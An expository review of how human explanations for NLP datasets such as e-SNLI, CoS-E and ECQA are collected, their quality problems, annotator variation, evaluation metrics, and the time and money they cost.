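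The wording of the request also affects what annotators mark. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, notes that "why does this text have this label?" is too open a question, so researchers ask something narrower. For positive film reviews, one team asked for the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the film, while another asked for all the words that reflected the sentiment. Given "Great cast, great script, weak ending", an annotator following the first instruction could stop after "great cast", but one following the second would have to mark both uses of "great". Herrewijnen and colleagues found that very few projects ask for all the evidence. If a model marks all the evidence in a text, its explanation will seem to conflict with that of a person who was asked only for enough to support the label.

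### The rules for e-SNLI

Camburu and colleagues collected e-SNLI on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They wanted one explanation for each training pair and three for each pair in the validation and test sets. The annotator saw both sentences and the gold label, highlighted the words that seemed essential, and then wrote an explanation using those words. The requirements depended on the label:

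| Label | Words to highlight | What the explanation had to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one in the premise | Every part of the hypothesis that the premise does not repeat |
| Contradiction | At least one in each sentence | At least one conflict |
| Neutral | Only words in the hypothesis | At least one thing the premise leaves open |

Annotators had to reuse at least half of the words they had highlighted, with the same spelling. Requiring all of them would have led to ungrammatical explanations. Annotators also had to include some words they had not highlighted, because a good explanation states how the key words are connected. In "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed", the added words "using hands" make that connection.

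Camburu and colleagues also asked for explanations that make sense on their own. They preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women", which means little to someone who hasn't read the pair.

The web page blocked any explanation shorter than three words and any copy of the premise or hypothesis. Many annotators got past these checks by joining the full premise and hypothesis with a stock phrase. For neutral pairs, a common result was "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". The researchers listed 56 such templates and searched the entire dataset for explanations fewer than ten edits away from one. Annotators rewrote the 11% that matched.

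This did not get rid of formulaic writing. Camburu and colleagues later identified 28 templates that the remaining explanations largely follow, such as "X is another form of Y" for entailment. They regard this as a natural consequence of the task, and Wiegreffe and Marasović agree that a template isn't necessarily a fault. Its value seems to depend on what fills the gaps. Pasting in two whole sentences adds nothing, but "a sprint is another form of running" identifies the words that matter and how they are related. Templates still cause trouble in training because, as Kumar and Talukdar found, a model can get the label from the form alone.

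To measure quality, the researchers graded 1,000 explanations by hand, allowing partial credit. They report an error rate of 9.62% overall:

| Label | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Entailment | 19.55% |
| Contradiction | 9.38% |
| Neutral | 7.26% |

Entailment was hardest partly because its rule was the strictest. Annotators had to justify every new part of the hypothesis, but they could finish sooner by mentioning only one. Many entailed hypotheses also only shorten the premise, which leaves little to explain, and people tended to repeat the hypothesis. Tan quotes a pair in which the premise describes men in green hats who appear to be at a gay pride festival, and the hypothesis is that men are attending a festival. The explanation reads, "The men are attending the festival."

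The overall error rate is lower than the rates for the three labels suggest. SNLI's labels are about equally common, so a random sample with these error rates should have an overall rate of about 12%. Perhaps the sample contained unusually few entailment pairs.

The number of annotators poses a larger problem. Camburu and colleagues report 6,325 workers who wrote an average of 860 explanations each, which would make 5.4 million explanations. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (Yao, Sen and colleagues, 2023) lists dataset sizes that imply about 608,000 explanations in e-SNLI, counting three for each validation and test pair. With that total, 6,325 workers would have written about 96 each, and an average of 860 would mean only about 700 workers. Rewriting 11% of the entries would explain only a small part of the difference.

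The correct number of explanations per annotator matters because a model can learn the habits of a few prolific annotators instead of the task. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite research in which this happened when each annotator covered between 100 and 1,000 examples, and they say e-SNLI is at risk because its annotators wrote 860 explanations each. If the correct figure is 96, e-SNLI would be just outside that range.

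### What went wrong with CoS-E

Rajani and colleagues followed a similar procedure for CoS-E, but with fewer rules. Annotators saw a multiple-choice question with its correct answer, highlighted at least one relevant word in the question, and wrote a short explanation. The web page required at least four words and rejected text copied straight from the question or choices. The researchers later removed some stock phrases. They asked annotators to base their explanations on the highlighted words, but don't report checking whether annotators did so.

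In the five-choice version of the dataset, the four-word explanation "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" is attached to 529 questions. Wiegreffe and Marasović think a single annotator probably pasted it in every time. They also found "health complications" 134 times, although it has only two words, so the length check can't have covered every entry. Variants of "this word is the most relevant" appear 522 times. Together, these three phrases account for nearly 11% of the dataset's 10,962 explanations.

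Narang and colleagues, who trained their T5 model on CoS-E, found other nonsense explanations in it. For a question about a little girl who thought boys had cooties, the gold explanation is "american horror comedy film directed". This would be hard to catch automatically because the words are real and appear in neither the question nor the answer choices.

The explanations also had less obvious problems. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) sorted all 1,221 explanations in the validation set by whether they added background knowledge and whether they gave away the answer.

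| | Gives away the answer | Doesn't give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background knowledge | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| Adds none | 44.8% | 43.7% |

88% of the explanations added nothing that would help a person understand the answer. About half of those just gave the answer away. For example, the answer to a question about cheap books was "discount store", and the explanation was "discount shop retail shop".

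In 2021, Shourya Aggarwal and colleagues responded by collecting ECQA for the same questions. Annotators wrote a sentence about each answer choice, saying why it was right or wrong, and the researchers had these combined into one explanation. These explanations average 64 words and punctuation marks, compared with nine in CoS-E. For a question about who waits with you in a reception area, CoS-E's explanation repeats the question with "people" in place of "what". ECQA's explanation also says that nobody can wait along with a motel or a chair.

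Sun and colleagues tested whether the extra work had produced better explanations. On 120 questions, their raters found background knowledge in 86% of ECQA's explanations and 30% of CoS-E's. The researchers also wrote dummy explanations that only turned the question and answer into a statement, and asked raters which version they would give to someone who lacked the background knowledge. Raters preferred ECQA's explanation to the dummy for 73% of questions. For CoS-E, they rejected both versions 92% of the time.

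Every ECQA explanation begins with the correct choice, so a model given the explanation can get the answer from the first sentence. Sun and colleagues suggest shuffling the sentences. ECQA's explanations are also more complete than CoS-E's and give away more. People who saw only the explanation and the choices could pick the right answer 78% of the time with ECQA, compared with 43% with CoS-E. This complicates the use of ECQA's explanations in training, but doesn't make them worse for a human reader, who usually knows the answer already.

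### Many right answers

Researchers can check labels by asking five people and taking the majority answer. This doesn't work for explanations, because five people may write five different correct sentences, leaving no majority.

A common substitute is BLEU, the score on which Narang and colleagues' model beat people. It counts the sequences of one to four words that a text shares with a reference. If pₙ is the share of the text's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, then

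BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^¼.

B is 1 unless the text is shorter than the reference, in which case it lowers the score.

If the reference is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed" and a second annotator writes "A person with a stick in their hand is carrying something," three of the second explanation's eleven words match, as does one of its ten pairs ("a stick"). No sequence of three words matches, so p₃ is zero and a good explanation scores 0. If someone instead copies the reference but leaves out "not", every word matches, as do eight of nine pairs, seven of eight triples and six of seven sequences of four. B is 0.90 because the text is one word short, and the explanation scores 82 even though it now means the opposite of the reference.

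Human explanations in e-SNLI had a BLEU score of only 22.51. This could mean that annotators were careless or that they gave equally good reasons in different words, and BLEU can't distinguish the two. Camburu and colleagues' model scored nearly as high, at 22.40, although about two-thirds of its explanations were wrong. The researchers concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task and graded explanations by hand.

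More recent work looks at how annotators reason instead of which words they use. *LiTEx* (2025) presents a scheme for sorting NLI explanations into eight kinds. Two kinds use knowledge from outside the text: everyday facts, and customs or typical causes. The other six rely on the text, for example on related word meanings, logical conflict, or the absence of something from the premise. The stick pair could have at least three kinds of explanation:

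- "Holding a stick takes a hand" states an everyday fact.
- "Nobody can hold something and be empty-handed at the same time" points to a logical conflict.
- "'Holds' and 'empty-handed' are opposites" compares meanings.

Under this scheme, 613 of 1,002 e-SNLI pairs with three explanations each (61%) had explanations of more than one kind, even though all three explained the same label. The share was 78% for entailment, 57% for contradiction and 48% for neutral, where most people simply say that the premise doesn't mention something. A few long explanations contained more than one kind of reasoning, so not all of this variation is between people. But e-SNLI has only one explanation for each training pair, and for most pairs another annotator might well have reasoned differently.

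### When annotators choose their own labels

Annotators in e-SNLI could differ only in how they argued for a fixed label. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) let people choose the label too. To build their dataset, LiveNLI, they had at least ten people label and explain each of 122 pairs from MultiNLI.

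Twelve of the pairs were chosen to catch careless workers because all five original annotators had agreed on the label. In one pair, the premise is that a museum is displaying some wax models, and the hypothesis is that thousands of people come to see them. The original label was neutral, but in LiveNLI 23% of the weight went to entailment, with the explanation that many people visit museums. Jiang and colleagues decided that these workers had not been careless. The majority label stayed the same for all twelve pairs, but some workers had chosen other labels and could defend them.

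Highlights were a poor guide to what people were thinking. Three annotators marked the same two words, "metaphor" and "simile", but chose three different labels. One thought every metaphor was a simile, another thought the two were different but could appear in the same text, and the third thought they were different and therefore in conflict. Agreement on which words to highlight was only 0.22, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Among people who chose the same label, it was only 0.25 to 0.31. Some of this disagreement is probably due to the web page, which let people drag across whole clauses when they meant a few words.

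Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, applied the LiTEx scheme to LiveNLI and tracked individual annotators. Of four people who had labelled the same 115 pairs, one relied on customs or typical causes in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 20% and 16%. Since the pairs were the same, the difference comes from personal habit. A model trained mainly on one person's explanations would learn that person's way of arguing.

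Annotators who agreed on a label did not always reason alike. When all four chose the same label, the overlap in their kinds of reasoning was 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.60 when they split two against two. In a second dataset, VariErr, the overlap fell more, from 0.76 under full agreement to 0.56. People also sometimes gave the same reason for different labels. For example, two annotators could both observe that the premise doesn't mention something, and one would call the pair neutral while the other called it a contradiction. These annotators disagree more about what the labels mean than about the sentences.

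The annotators' backgrounds may also matter. For *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) collected labels and highlights from 744 Black, Latino and white people in the United States, split into younger and older groups, on film and other reviews and questions from CoS-E. Even where the groups agreed on a label, they differed systematically in the words they highlighted. The team then ran two attribution methods on 16 language models and found that the models' highlights matched those of older and white annotators best. This is weak evidence about what the models were using, since attribution methods often disagree with one another, but it is better evidence that a "human" standard can favour some people's reasons over others'.

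### What people know about their own reasons

Collecting explanations from people assumes that they can explain their judgements if they take enough care. Psychologists have long doubted this. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the rightmost pair. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and almost everyone denied that it could have influenced them.

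Tan applies this research to NLP datasets and adds examples closer to the nurse's case. In one study of admissions decisions, people used legitimate information about applicants to justify preferences based on race. A recruiter who turned the nurse down because of her association membership might sincerely cite the gap in her employment. If a hospital trained a model on such explanations, the model would learn to give respectable reasons for biased decisions.

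This objection is weaker for NLI. An annotator who explains why holding a stick rules out being empty-handed can make an argument from shared knowledge that anyone can check, without having to report on their own thinking. In e-SNLI, the annotators hadn't chosen the labels they explained, so they had no decision of their own to report.

But people can also fail at arguments of this kind. Tan points out that predicting something takes less understanding than explaining it. Most drivers know that the car will start when they turn the key, but few can say why. Likewise, most people know that one shouldn't slap a stranger, but would struggle to derive this from a theory of morality. Everyday explanations, including those crowdworkers write, also leave out most of the steps, so they don't give researchers the complete reasoning. The stick explanation doesn't mention that people hold things in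 their hands, or that someone holding something in one hand isn't empty-handed, because any reader can supply this.

For some tasks, people do not know the answer. Tan distinguishes tasks in which a model imitates human judgement, such as NLI, from those in which events determine the label, such as predicting whether a message will become popular or a treatment will work. In the second kind, a model may find patterns that no person has noticed, so annotators cannot write them down. Wiegreffe and Marasović mention lie detection and predicting reoffending as tasks that people may be unable to explain even after intensive training. These tasks include some of the decisions that people most need explained.

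Even a perfect explanation from an annotator would explain only the label, since the annotator knows nothing about the model that will learn from it.

### Whether a model can use what people wrote

If human highlights mark the right evidence, an accurate model should predict the label from them. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested this in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*. They found that human highlights often scored badly on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the deletion scores from ERASER.

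They first had to correct the scores. Suppose a model decides whether online comments contain personal attacks, and is 95% confident that a polite comment doesn't. Given an empty text, it might be 94% confident, because most comments are harmless. Any highlight that leaves its confidence at 94% then looks almost perfectly sufficient, although it contributed nothing. Carton and colleagues therefore compare each highlight with an empty one:

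normalised sufficiency = (m(r) − m(empty)) / (m(x) − m(empty)).

Here m(x) is the model's confidence in its prediction given the full text, m(r) is its confidence given only the highlighted words, and m(empty) is its confidence given no text. When m(r) lies between m(empty) and m(x), the score is the share of the gap between m(empty) and m(x) that the highlight closes. In this example, the score is zero. By this measure, highlights for comments without an attack were barely more informative than no highlight.

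A comment counts as harmless because it contains no insult, so there is nothing to highlight as evidence. Highlights also worked poorly for neutral e-SNLI pairs. Annotators made them only as a step towards the written explanations, which alone can justify a neutral label. Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that researchers shouldn't use these highlights to develop or judge models and, before collecting any, should ask whether a highlight can justify the label.

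Low comprehensiveness is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the annotator chose poorly, that the text contains redundant evidence, or that the model uses different evidence. If a review contains "great" twice and the annotator marks one of them, the highlight is a fair justification, but deleting it will hardly change the model's prediction because the other "great" remains. The score also depends on the model, and Carton and colleagues found that it could keep changing during training after accuracy had settled.

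Yao and colleagues similarly test whether free-text explanations help a model get the answer right. They trained one copy of T5 on the task alone and another on the task with the human explanation added to the input. They then gave both copies human explanations during testing.

| Dataset | No explanations | Explanations in testing only | Explanations in training and testing | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
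| ECQA | 57.2% | 74.6% | 98.9% | 0.591 |
| CoS-E, five choices | 60.8% | 61.0% | 80.3% | 0.197 |
| CoS-E, three choices | 69.5% | 64.5% | 87.8% | 0.133 |
| e-SNLI | 90.7% | 67.6% | 98.1% | −0.157 |
| ComVE | 88.0% | 52.7% | 94.9% | −0.284 |

ComVE asks which of two sentences goes against common sense. The combined score is the sum of the two middle columns, which show the gains over having no explanations. For ECQA, that is 0.174 + 0.417 = 0.591.

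Human explanations improved accuracy on every dataset, including CoS-E, when models were trained with them. Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that even explanations people consider poor can help. But much of the gain may come from explanations that give away the answer, as in Rajani and colleagues' test with human explanations. Adding more training examples made little further difference, which fits this possibility, since models can easily learn to find the answer in a sentence. When Sun and colleagues controlled for explanations that gave away the answer without adding knowledge, some benefit remained, so leakage probably doesn't explain all of the gain.

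In the tests without training, adding a human explanation to an e-SNLI pair lowered accuracy by 23 points, mostly because of errors on neutral pairs. Yao and colleagues suspect the wording is the cause. Explanations of neutral pairs are full of phrases like "doesn't mean", and a model that has never seen explanations may take the negation as a sign of contradiction. They advise annotators to avoid counterexamples and to use precise words for how concepts are related. That seems too great a sacrifice to suit a 2020 model, because a counterexample such as "the child could be her niece" shows a person exactly why the pair at the swing is neutral. CoS-E gets a higher combined score than e-SNLI, although people find e-SNLI's explanations far better, so the score measures usefulness to a particular model more than quality.

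### Ways to get better explanations

Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend starting with a pilot study, in which a few people explain some examples however they like. If most of the explanations follow the same pattern, the researchers can build that pattern into the form that annotators fill in. For NLI, the form might have fields for a phrase from each sentence and the relation between them, which would have made many of e-SNLI's templates unnecessary. If no pattern emerges, free text is the better choice, but it will need more supervision.

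Instructions can also rule out bad habits. Jiang and colleagues told their annotators not to write "just because X doesn't mean Y" but to say when X would not mean Y. They also required at least ten words per explanation. The explanations averaged 29 words and punctuation marks, about twice as many as e-SNLI's, and had a wider vocabulary even with the same number of explanations per pair. Part of the difference is probably due to MultiNLI's more complicated sentences.

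Training the annotators takes more effort. For VCR, a 2019 dataset of questions about images, Rowan Zellers and colleagues made workers pass an exam that included writing an explanation, which the researchers read. The lead author reviewed new work every 48 hours and sent the workers feedback. Some of the best workers rated about one in 50 tasks, and the researchers dropped workers who received low ratings. Almost every explanation in VCR is unique. Reviewing CoS-E every two days would have exposed the repeated explanation about rivers long before it was attached to 529 questions.

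Another option is to have a second person improve each explanation. A few projects already ask other workers to judge explanations and throw out the bad ones. Wiegreffe and Marasović propose having these workers edit the explanations as well. In one NLI experiment, people who edited existing hypotheses left fewer words that hint at the label than people who wrote hypotheses from scratch. When Wiegreffe and Marasović made their proposal, nobody had shown the same for explanations, and an editor may accept a draft's reasoning without looking for a better argument. The rejected drafts are also useful as examples of what a model shouldn't write.

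Their review also gives e-SNLI-VE as an example of what can go wrong without this step. To make the dataset, researchers replaced each SNLI premise with the photo it had originally described, and kept the labels and explanations. The people who wrote the hypotheses had never seen the photos, so a hypothesis that was neutral given the caption could be clearly true or false given the photo, and its explanation would then support the wrong label. The researchers redid the labels and explanations of the neutral pairs in the validation and test sets, but others have argued that flaws in the training set still make it poorly suited to training models.

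Since an example can have many good explanations, researchers can also collect several for each one, using a large pool of people and limiting how many each person writes. In LiveNLI, the variety of words levelled off after about five explanations of the same label, and Jiang and colleagues suggest five as a compromise between diversity and budget. Collecting five per pair for e-SNLI's training set would have required about 2.7 million explanations.

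## What the explanations cost

Collecting 2.7 million explanations would be expensive, and the cost depends on how long each one takes. Most studies that have measured this compare the time needed to label a text with the time needed to label it and highlight the reasons. The measured increase ranges from about 7% to 350%. Highlighting might add little time because annotators have already read the text and noticed some evidence when choosing a label.

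### How long highlights take

*Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) proposed having annotators highlight their reasons so that a classifier could learn from fewer examples. To find out how long this would take, the team timed two of its own members and two paid students as they annotated full-length film reviews. Each person labelled 50 reviews as positive or negative, highlighted reasons in 50 others whose labels they already knew, and did both for a further 50. Because reviews differ in length, the team reported minutes per kilobyte (roughly 1,000 characters).

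| Annotator | Label only | Label and highlights | Ratio | Passages marked per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 0.252 | 0.399 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Student 2 | 0.112 | 0.505 | 4.5 | 10.1 |
| Researcher 1 | 0.150 | 0.288 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| Researcher 2 | 0.422 | 1.01 | 2.4 | 11.4 |

Highlighting roughly doubled the time for everyone except the second student, who took 4.5 times as long. This student's ratio is high because they labelled faster than anyone else, at about 28 seconds per review, and marked twice as many passages as the first student, not because they highlighted slowly. The second researcher took twice as long as this student to label and highlight, and has a lower ratio only because they also labelled slowly. Highlighting added about 35 to 145 seconds to a review of typical length.

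Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, repeated the comparison with far more people. They recruited 332 participants through the crowdsourcing site Prolific and gave each the same ten film reviews. Participants who chose a label and highlighted reasons took about 2.5 times as long as those who only chose a label. Those who also had to highlight evidence for the opposite label, such as praise in a negative review, took about 3.8 times as long.

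The wording of the instructions did not significantly affect how long participants took, but the software did. Some participants could not drag the mouse across a phrase and had to click on each word. They finished sooner, probably because they marked far fewer words, typically about 5% of the text instead of 14%.

*Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) reports almost no increase in time. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether web pages were relevant to a search query. In one version of the task, they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support their decision. Workers who completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with the excerpt and 27 seconds without it. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) reports the same times, but it extends the same experiment and so doesn't independently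 confirm the result.

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) had 178 Mechanical Turk workers annotate the same 200 single sentences from film reviews, with three workers for each sentence. Choosing a label took 140.56 seconds on average, highlighting the reasons for a known label took 110.31 seconds, and doing both took 263.10 seconds, 1.9 times as long as choosing the label alone.

A recent result is closer to McDonnell and colleagues'. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), choosing the better of two long answers from language models took annotators 419 seconds. Also marking passages brought the total to 455 seconds, only 9% more, although annotators marked nearly five passages they disliked in each answer.

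| Study | What people read | What they marked | Time compared with a judgement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaidan and colleagues | Full film reviews | 5 to 11 passages | 1.6 to 4.5 times |
| Sullivan and colleagues | Full film reviews | About 14% of the words | 2.5 times |
| Joshi and colleagues | Single sentences | Supporting words | 1.9 times |
| *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* | Two long answers | Passages in both answers | 1.09 times |
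| McDonnell and colleagues, experienced workers | Web pages | One excerpt | 1.07 times |

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the difference probably comes from how much reading the two jobs share. Someone comparing two long answers to a difficult question has to study both closely before choosing, and by then knows which passages were bad. Marking those passages takes little time compared with seven minutes of reading. Zaidan and colleagues' four annotators also benefited from shared reading, each saving between 4% and 38% of the time by labelling and highlighting together instead of separately.

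The sentences in Joshi and colleagues' study take only a few seconds to read, so combining labelling and explaining could save little reading time. In fact, doing both together took slightly longer (263 seconds) than doing them separately (251 seconds in total). Sullivan and colleagues used long reviews but put the label and the highlights on separate screens. Their participants had to choose a label first and then go back through the review for evidence, which would have reduced the time saved.

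The amount of marking matters too, since marking one excerpt from a web page is much less work than marking eleven passages in a film review. McDonnell and colleagues' workers could skip the excerpt by typing a fixed phrase when nothing on the page supported their judgement, as on a page made up mostly of images. They did this about 10% of the time.

McDonnell and colleagues' workers were slower at first when they had to supply excerpts, but with practice the gap closed over their first 20 tasks. Only 8% of workers got that far, although they made about half of the judgements, so the average for the whole dataset must be longer than 29 seconds. Workers could also choose which tasks to continue with, and those who found copying excerpts tedious may have left early, leaving the ones who were quick at it. Zaidan and colleagues' annotators could not drop out in this way because they had to finish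 all 150 reviews.

The times don't measure quite the same thing either. A Mechanical Turk worker took 141 seconds to decide whether one sentence was positive, which is odd because the slowest of Zaidan and colleagues' annotators labelled a whole review in 104. Joshi and colleagues' times may include reading the instructions, loading the page and taking breaks. If so, the ratio between their times is more reliable than the times themselves.

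This suggests that a hospital recruiter who already has to read the nurse's whole application could mark one decisive line in almost no extra time. Marking every line that counted for or against her would add much more time, perhaps as much as reading a second application.

### Written explanations take longer

Highlights take less time to produce than free-text explanations. To write a free-text explanation, the annotator has to find the evidence, work out how it supports the label and explain this in a sentence, and practice can speed up only some of that work. There are fewer timings for written explanations, and none of those below compares the time needed to label an example with the time needed to explain it as directly as the studies of highlights do.

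*Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2023) comes closest to giving a price per explanation. It used multiple-choice questions from graduate admissions tests, which ask, for example, what mistake an argument makes. Workers saw the correct answer and wrote one sentence about each of the four options, explaining why it was right or wrong. Kawabata and Sugawara based the pay on an estimate, not a measurement, of seven to ten minutes per question, or 105 to 150 seconds per sentence.

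Spoken explanations can take longer still. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judged how harmless or helpful a model's replies were, then explained their reasoning aloud. A judgement took just under a minute on average, while the spoken explanation took between 4.6 and 5.1 minutes, about five times as long. But people also described how they understood the conversation and evaluated the reply, so they said much more than an e-SNLI annotator would write. Five minutes is better treated as a high estimate for a short written explanation.

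Kutlu and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Drapeau and others in which workers had to justify their labels in their own words and then reconsider them after seeing an opposing argument. The labels became more accurate, but the justifications cost extra, and with a fixed budget it was better to collect more labels. Kutlu and colleagues see a trade-off between what a worker can express and how easily anyone can check it. An excerpt is quick to supply, and a program can confirm that it comes from the page, but it can't express anything that isn't on the page.

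### Pay per hour and price per explanation

An explanation can look cheap because it is quick to produce or because the annotator earns very little. ERASER, the paper that introduced the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, reports the prices paid for new highlights on three of its datasets, and they show both effects. The annotators had to mark all the evidence in a document, not just enough to support the label.

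| Documents | Annotators | Average time | Price each | Implied hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Fluent English speakers | 5 minutes | About $0.71 | $8.50 |
| Encyclopedia articles | Mechanical Turk workers | 21 minutes | $1.50 | About $4.30 |
| Reports of medical trials | Medical professionals | 31 minutes | $13 | About $25 |

The researchers paid $1.50 for each set of highlights on an encyclopedia article and collected three sets per article, so each finished article cost $4.50. They hadn't expected the articles to take so long, and say that the low pay was unintended. At $16 an hour, each set would have cost $5.60.

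McDonnell and colleagues paid $0.05 per judgement, or about $6 an hour for an experienced worker. In a pilot study they had offered $0.10 for a judgement with an excerpt, but experienced workers were nearly as fast with the excerpt as without it, so they paid $0.05 for both versions in the main study. Newcomers took longer to supply an excerpt and so earned less per hour.

Other teams have paid more. Kawabata and Sugawara aimed for at least $12 an hour, Joshi and colleagues paid more than $16, and Sullivan and colleagues paid $10 for a median of 33 minutes' work, or about $18 an hour. Some argue that researchers should pay at least the American minimum wage wherever the worker lives. Kutlu and colleagues worry that this would drive work away from open platforms to companies that manage their own annotators, one of which charged its clients $6.12 an hour. The hourly rate alone can change the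 price of the same explanation threefold.

### Paying for work that nobody can use

The price of a usable explanation includes the cost of finding and discarding bad ones. Kawabata and Sugawara published every step of this process for their dataset. They paid $2.00 for each of 1,200 questions, which gave them 4,800 one-sentence explanations for $2,400. They then paid other workers $0.30 per explanation to identify the answer option it was about. If a worker picked the wrong option, the researchers discarded the explanation as too vague. This check cost another $1,440 and left 3,828 explanations, which raised the cost of each from 50 cents to about a dollar, not counting the tests that workers had to pass to take part.

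Better-qualified annotators might waste less, but expertise is hard to buy on a crowdsourcing site. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked people to decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment meant a group, one specific person or nobody in particular. The task produced labels rather than explanations, but the problem of waste is the same. Workers on Prolific earned £15 an hour, a high rate for the site, and labelled 48 comments in about an hour, so each label cost about 31p. Those who said they had expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, which brought the cost of a correct label to about 46p. Workers who didn't claim this expertise did just as well, at 69.0%.

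Hartmann recruited seven students locally for their good results in linguistics classes. They scored 80.8%, though with so few students the difference could be due to chance. Someone who gets the label wrong will presumably also give a bad reason for it, so a project that collects labels and explanations together pays for both a wrong label and a bad explanation.

People still have to check explanations that a model writes. In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026), programmers with three to five years of experience checked 1,756 model-written explanations of errors in computer code. Two programmers judged each explanation, and a third joined in when they were unsure or disagreed. The work took 178 hours, or about six minutes per explanation. They judged 69% of the explanations incorrect, so each correct one took about 20 minutes of checking. Explanations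 of code are harder to check than explanations of a sentence about a stick, but explanations of hiring decisions may well be closer in difficulty to those of code.

### A budget for e-SNLI

These figures allow a rough estimate of what a dataset the size of e-SNLI would cost to collect. Suppose it has 608,000 explanations, each takes 110 seconds, annotators earn $16 an hour, and every explanation is usable. The total is then

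608,000 × 110 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 18,600 hours,

which is about ten people working full-time for a year. At $16 an hour, they would earn about $297,000. One hundred explanations would take about three hours and cost $49.

The 110 seconds is Joshi and colleagues' time for highlighting the reasons for a known label in one sentence. The e-SNLI annotators also knew the label, but they had to read two sentences and write an explanation as well as highlight words. That should take longer, but Joshi and colleagues' times look long, and people who write dozens of explanations get faster. Kawabata and Sugawara's estimate for one written sentence is similar, at 105 to 150 seconds, although their questions were much harder. So 110 seconds is only a reasonable guess, and the total is not what Camburu and colleagues paid.

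The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. "Discarded" means annotators write enough extra explanations to replace the ones thrown away.

| Assumption changed | Hours for 608,000 | Cost of 608,000 | Cost of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18,600 | $297,000 | $49 |
| 30 seconds each | 5,100 | $81,000 | $13 |
| 5 minutes each | 50,700 | $811,000 | $133 |
| $6 an hour | 18,600 | $111,000 | $18 |
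| $50 an hour | 18,600 | $929,000 | $153 |
| One in five discarded | 23,200 | $372,000 | $61 |
| One in five discarded, after a one-minute check of each | 35,900 | $574,000 | $94 |

Discarded work and checking together nearly double the cost, roughly as they did for Kawabata and Sugawara. These totals exclude the platform's commission and the time researchers spend writing instructions, running pilots and dealing with complaints. Joshi and colleagues, for example, exchanged emails with workers whose submissions they had rejected, and reversed many of the rejections.

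Collecting five explanations for each training pair, to capture the different ways people reason, would take about 82,500 hours and cost $1.3 million on the original assumptions. At the $13 per document that the medical professionals received, even one explanation for each of 608,000 documents would cost $7.9 million. Nobody is likely to pay that for a research dataset, so the realistic choice in specialist fields is between a few explanations from experts and many from people who don't know the subject.

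A hospital's explanations would be among the more expensive, because its annotators would have to understand the licensing rules and an application is longer than a photo caption. If recruiters who cost $50 an hour spent ten minutes on each explanation, 2,000 explanations would take 333 hours and cost about $16,700. A large hospital could afford that, but 2,000 is less than 0.4% of the number of explanations in e-SNLI. The hospital would also have to pay for new explanations whenever its criteria changed enough to make the old ones wrong.

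The number of explanations affects the cost far more than anything else in these calculations. In the table, changing the time or the pay alters the cost by a factor of ten at most, while going from 608,000 explanations to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 6,000.

### Whether more labels would be a better use of the time

Time spent collecting explanations could instead be spent collecting more labels, which also make a model more accurate. Sullivan and colleagues therefore argue that highlights are worth collecting only if they help as much as 2.5 times as many labels would.

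Zaidan and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing this. They trained a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word in a film review. For every highlighted passage, they made a copy of the review with that passage deleted, and trained the classifier to be less sure of the label for the copy. For a positive review, the condition is

w · x − w · v ≥ μ,

where x is the full review, v is the copy without the passage, w is the list of word weights and μ is the smallest acceptable drop in the score. The classifier can violate the condition, but pays a penalty for doing so. This tells it which words should matter, whereas a label alone leaves it to work this out from hundreds of words.

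With 1,600 training reviews, highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. The last two columns below compare equal amounts of work by counting a review with highlights as either 2 or 2.5 plain labels.

| Training reviews | Reviews with highlights | Accuracy | Work if highlights double the time | Work if they take 2.5 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 86.9% | 800 | 800 |
| 800 | 400 | 89.2% | 1,200 | 1,400 |
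| 800 | 800 | 89.3% | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| 1,600 | 0 | 88.5% | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 1,600 | 800 | 91.7% | 2,400 | 2,800 |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 92.2% | 3,200 | 4,000 |

Labelling 800 reviews and highlighting half of them gave better accuracy than labelling 1,600, and took less work by either conversion. Highlighting the other half added almost nothing. For someone like the second student, who took 4.5 times as long per review when highlighting, labelling 800 and highlighting 400 of them would take as much work as labelling 2,200, so the advantage would be doubtful.

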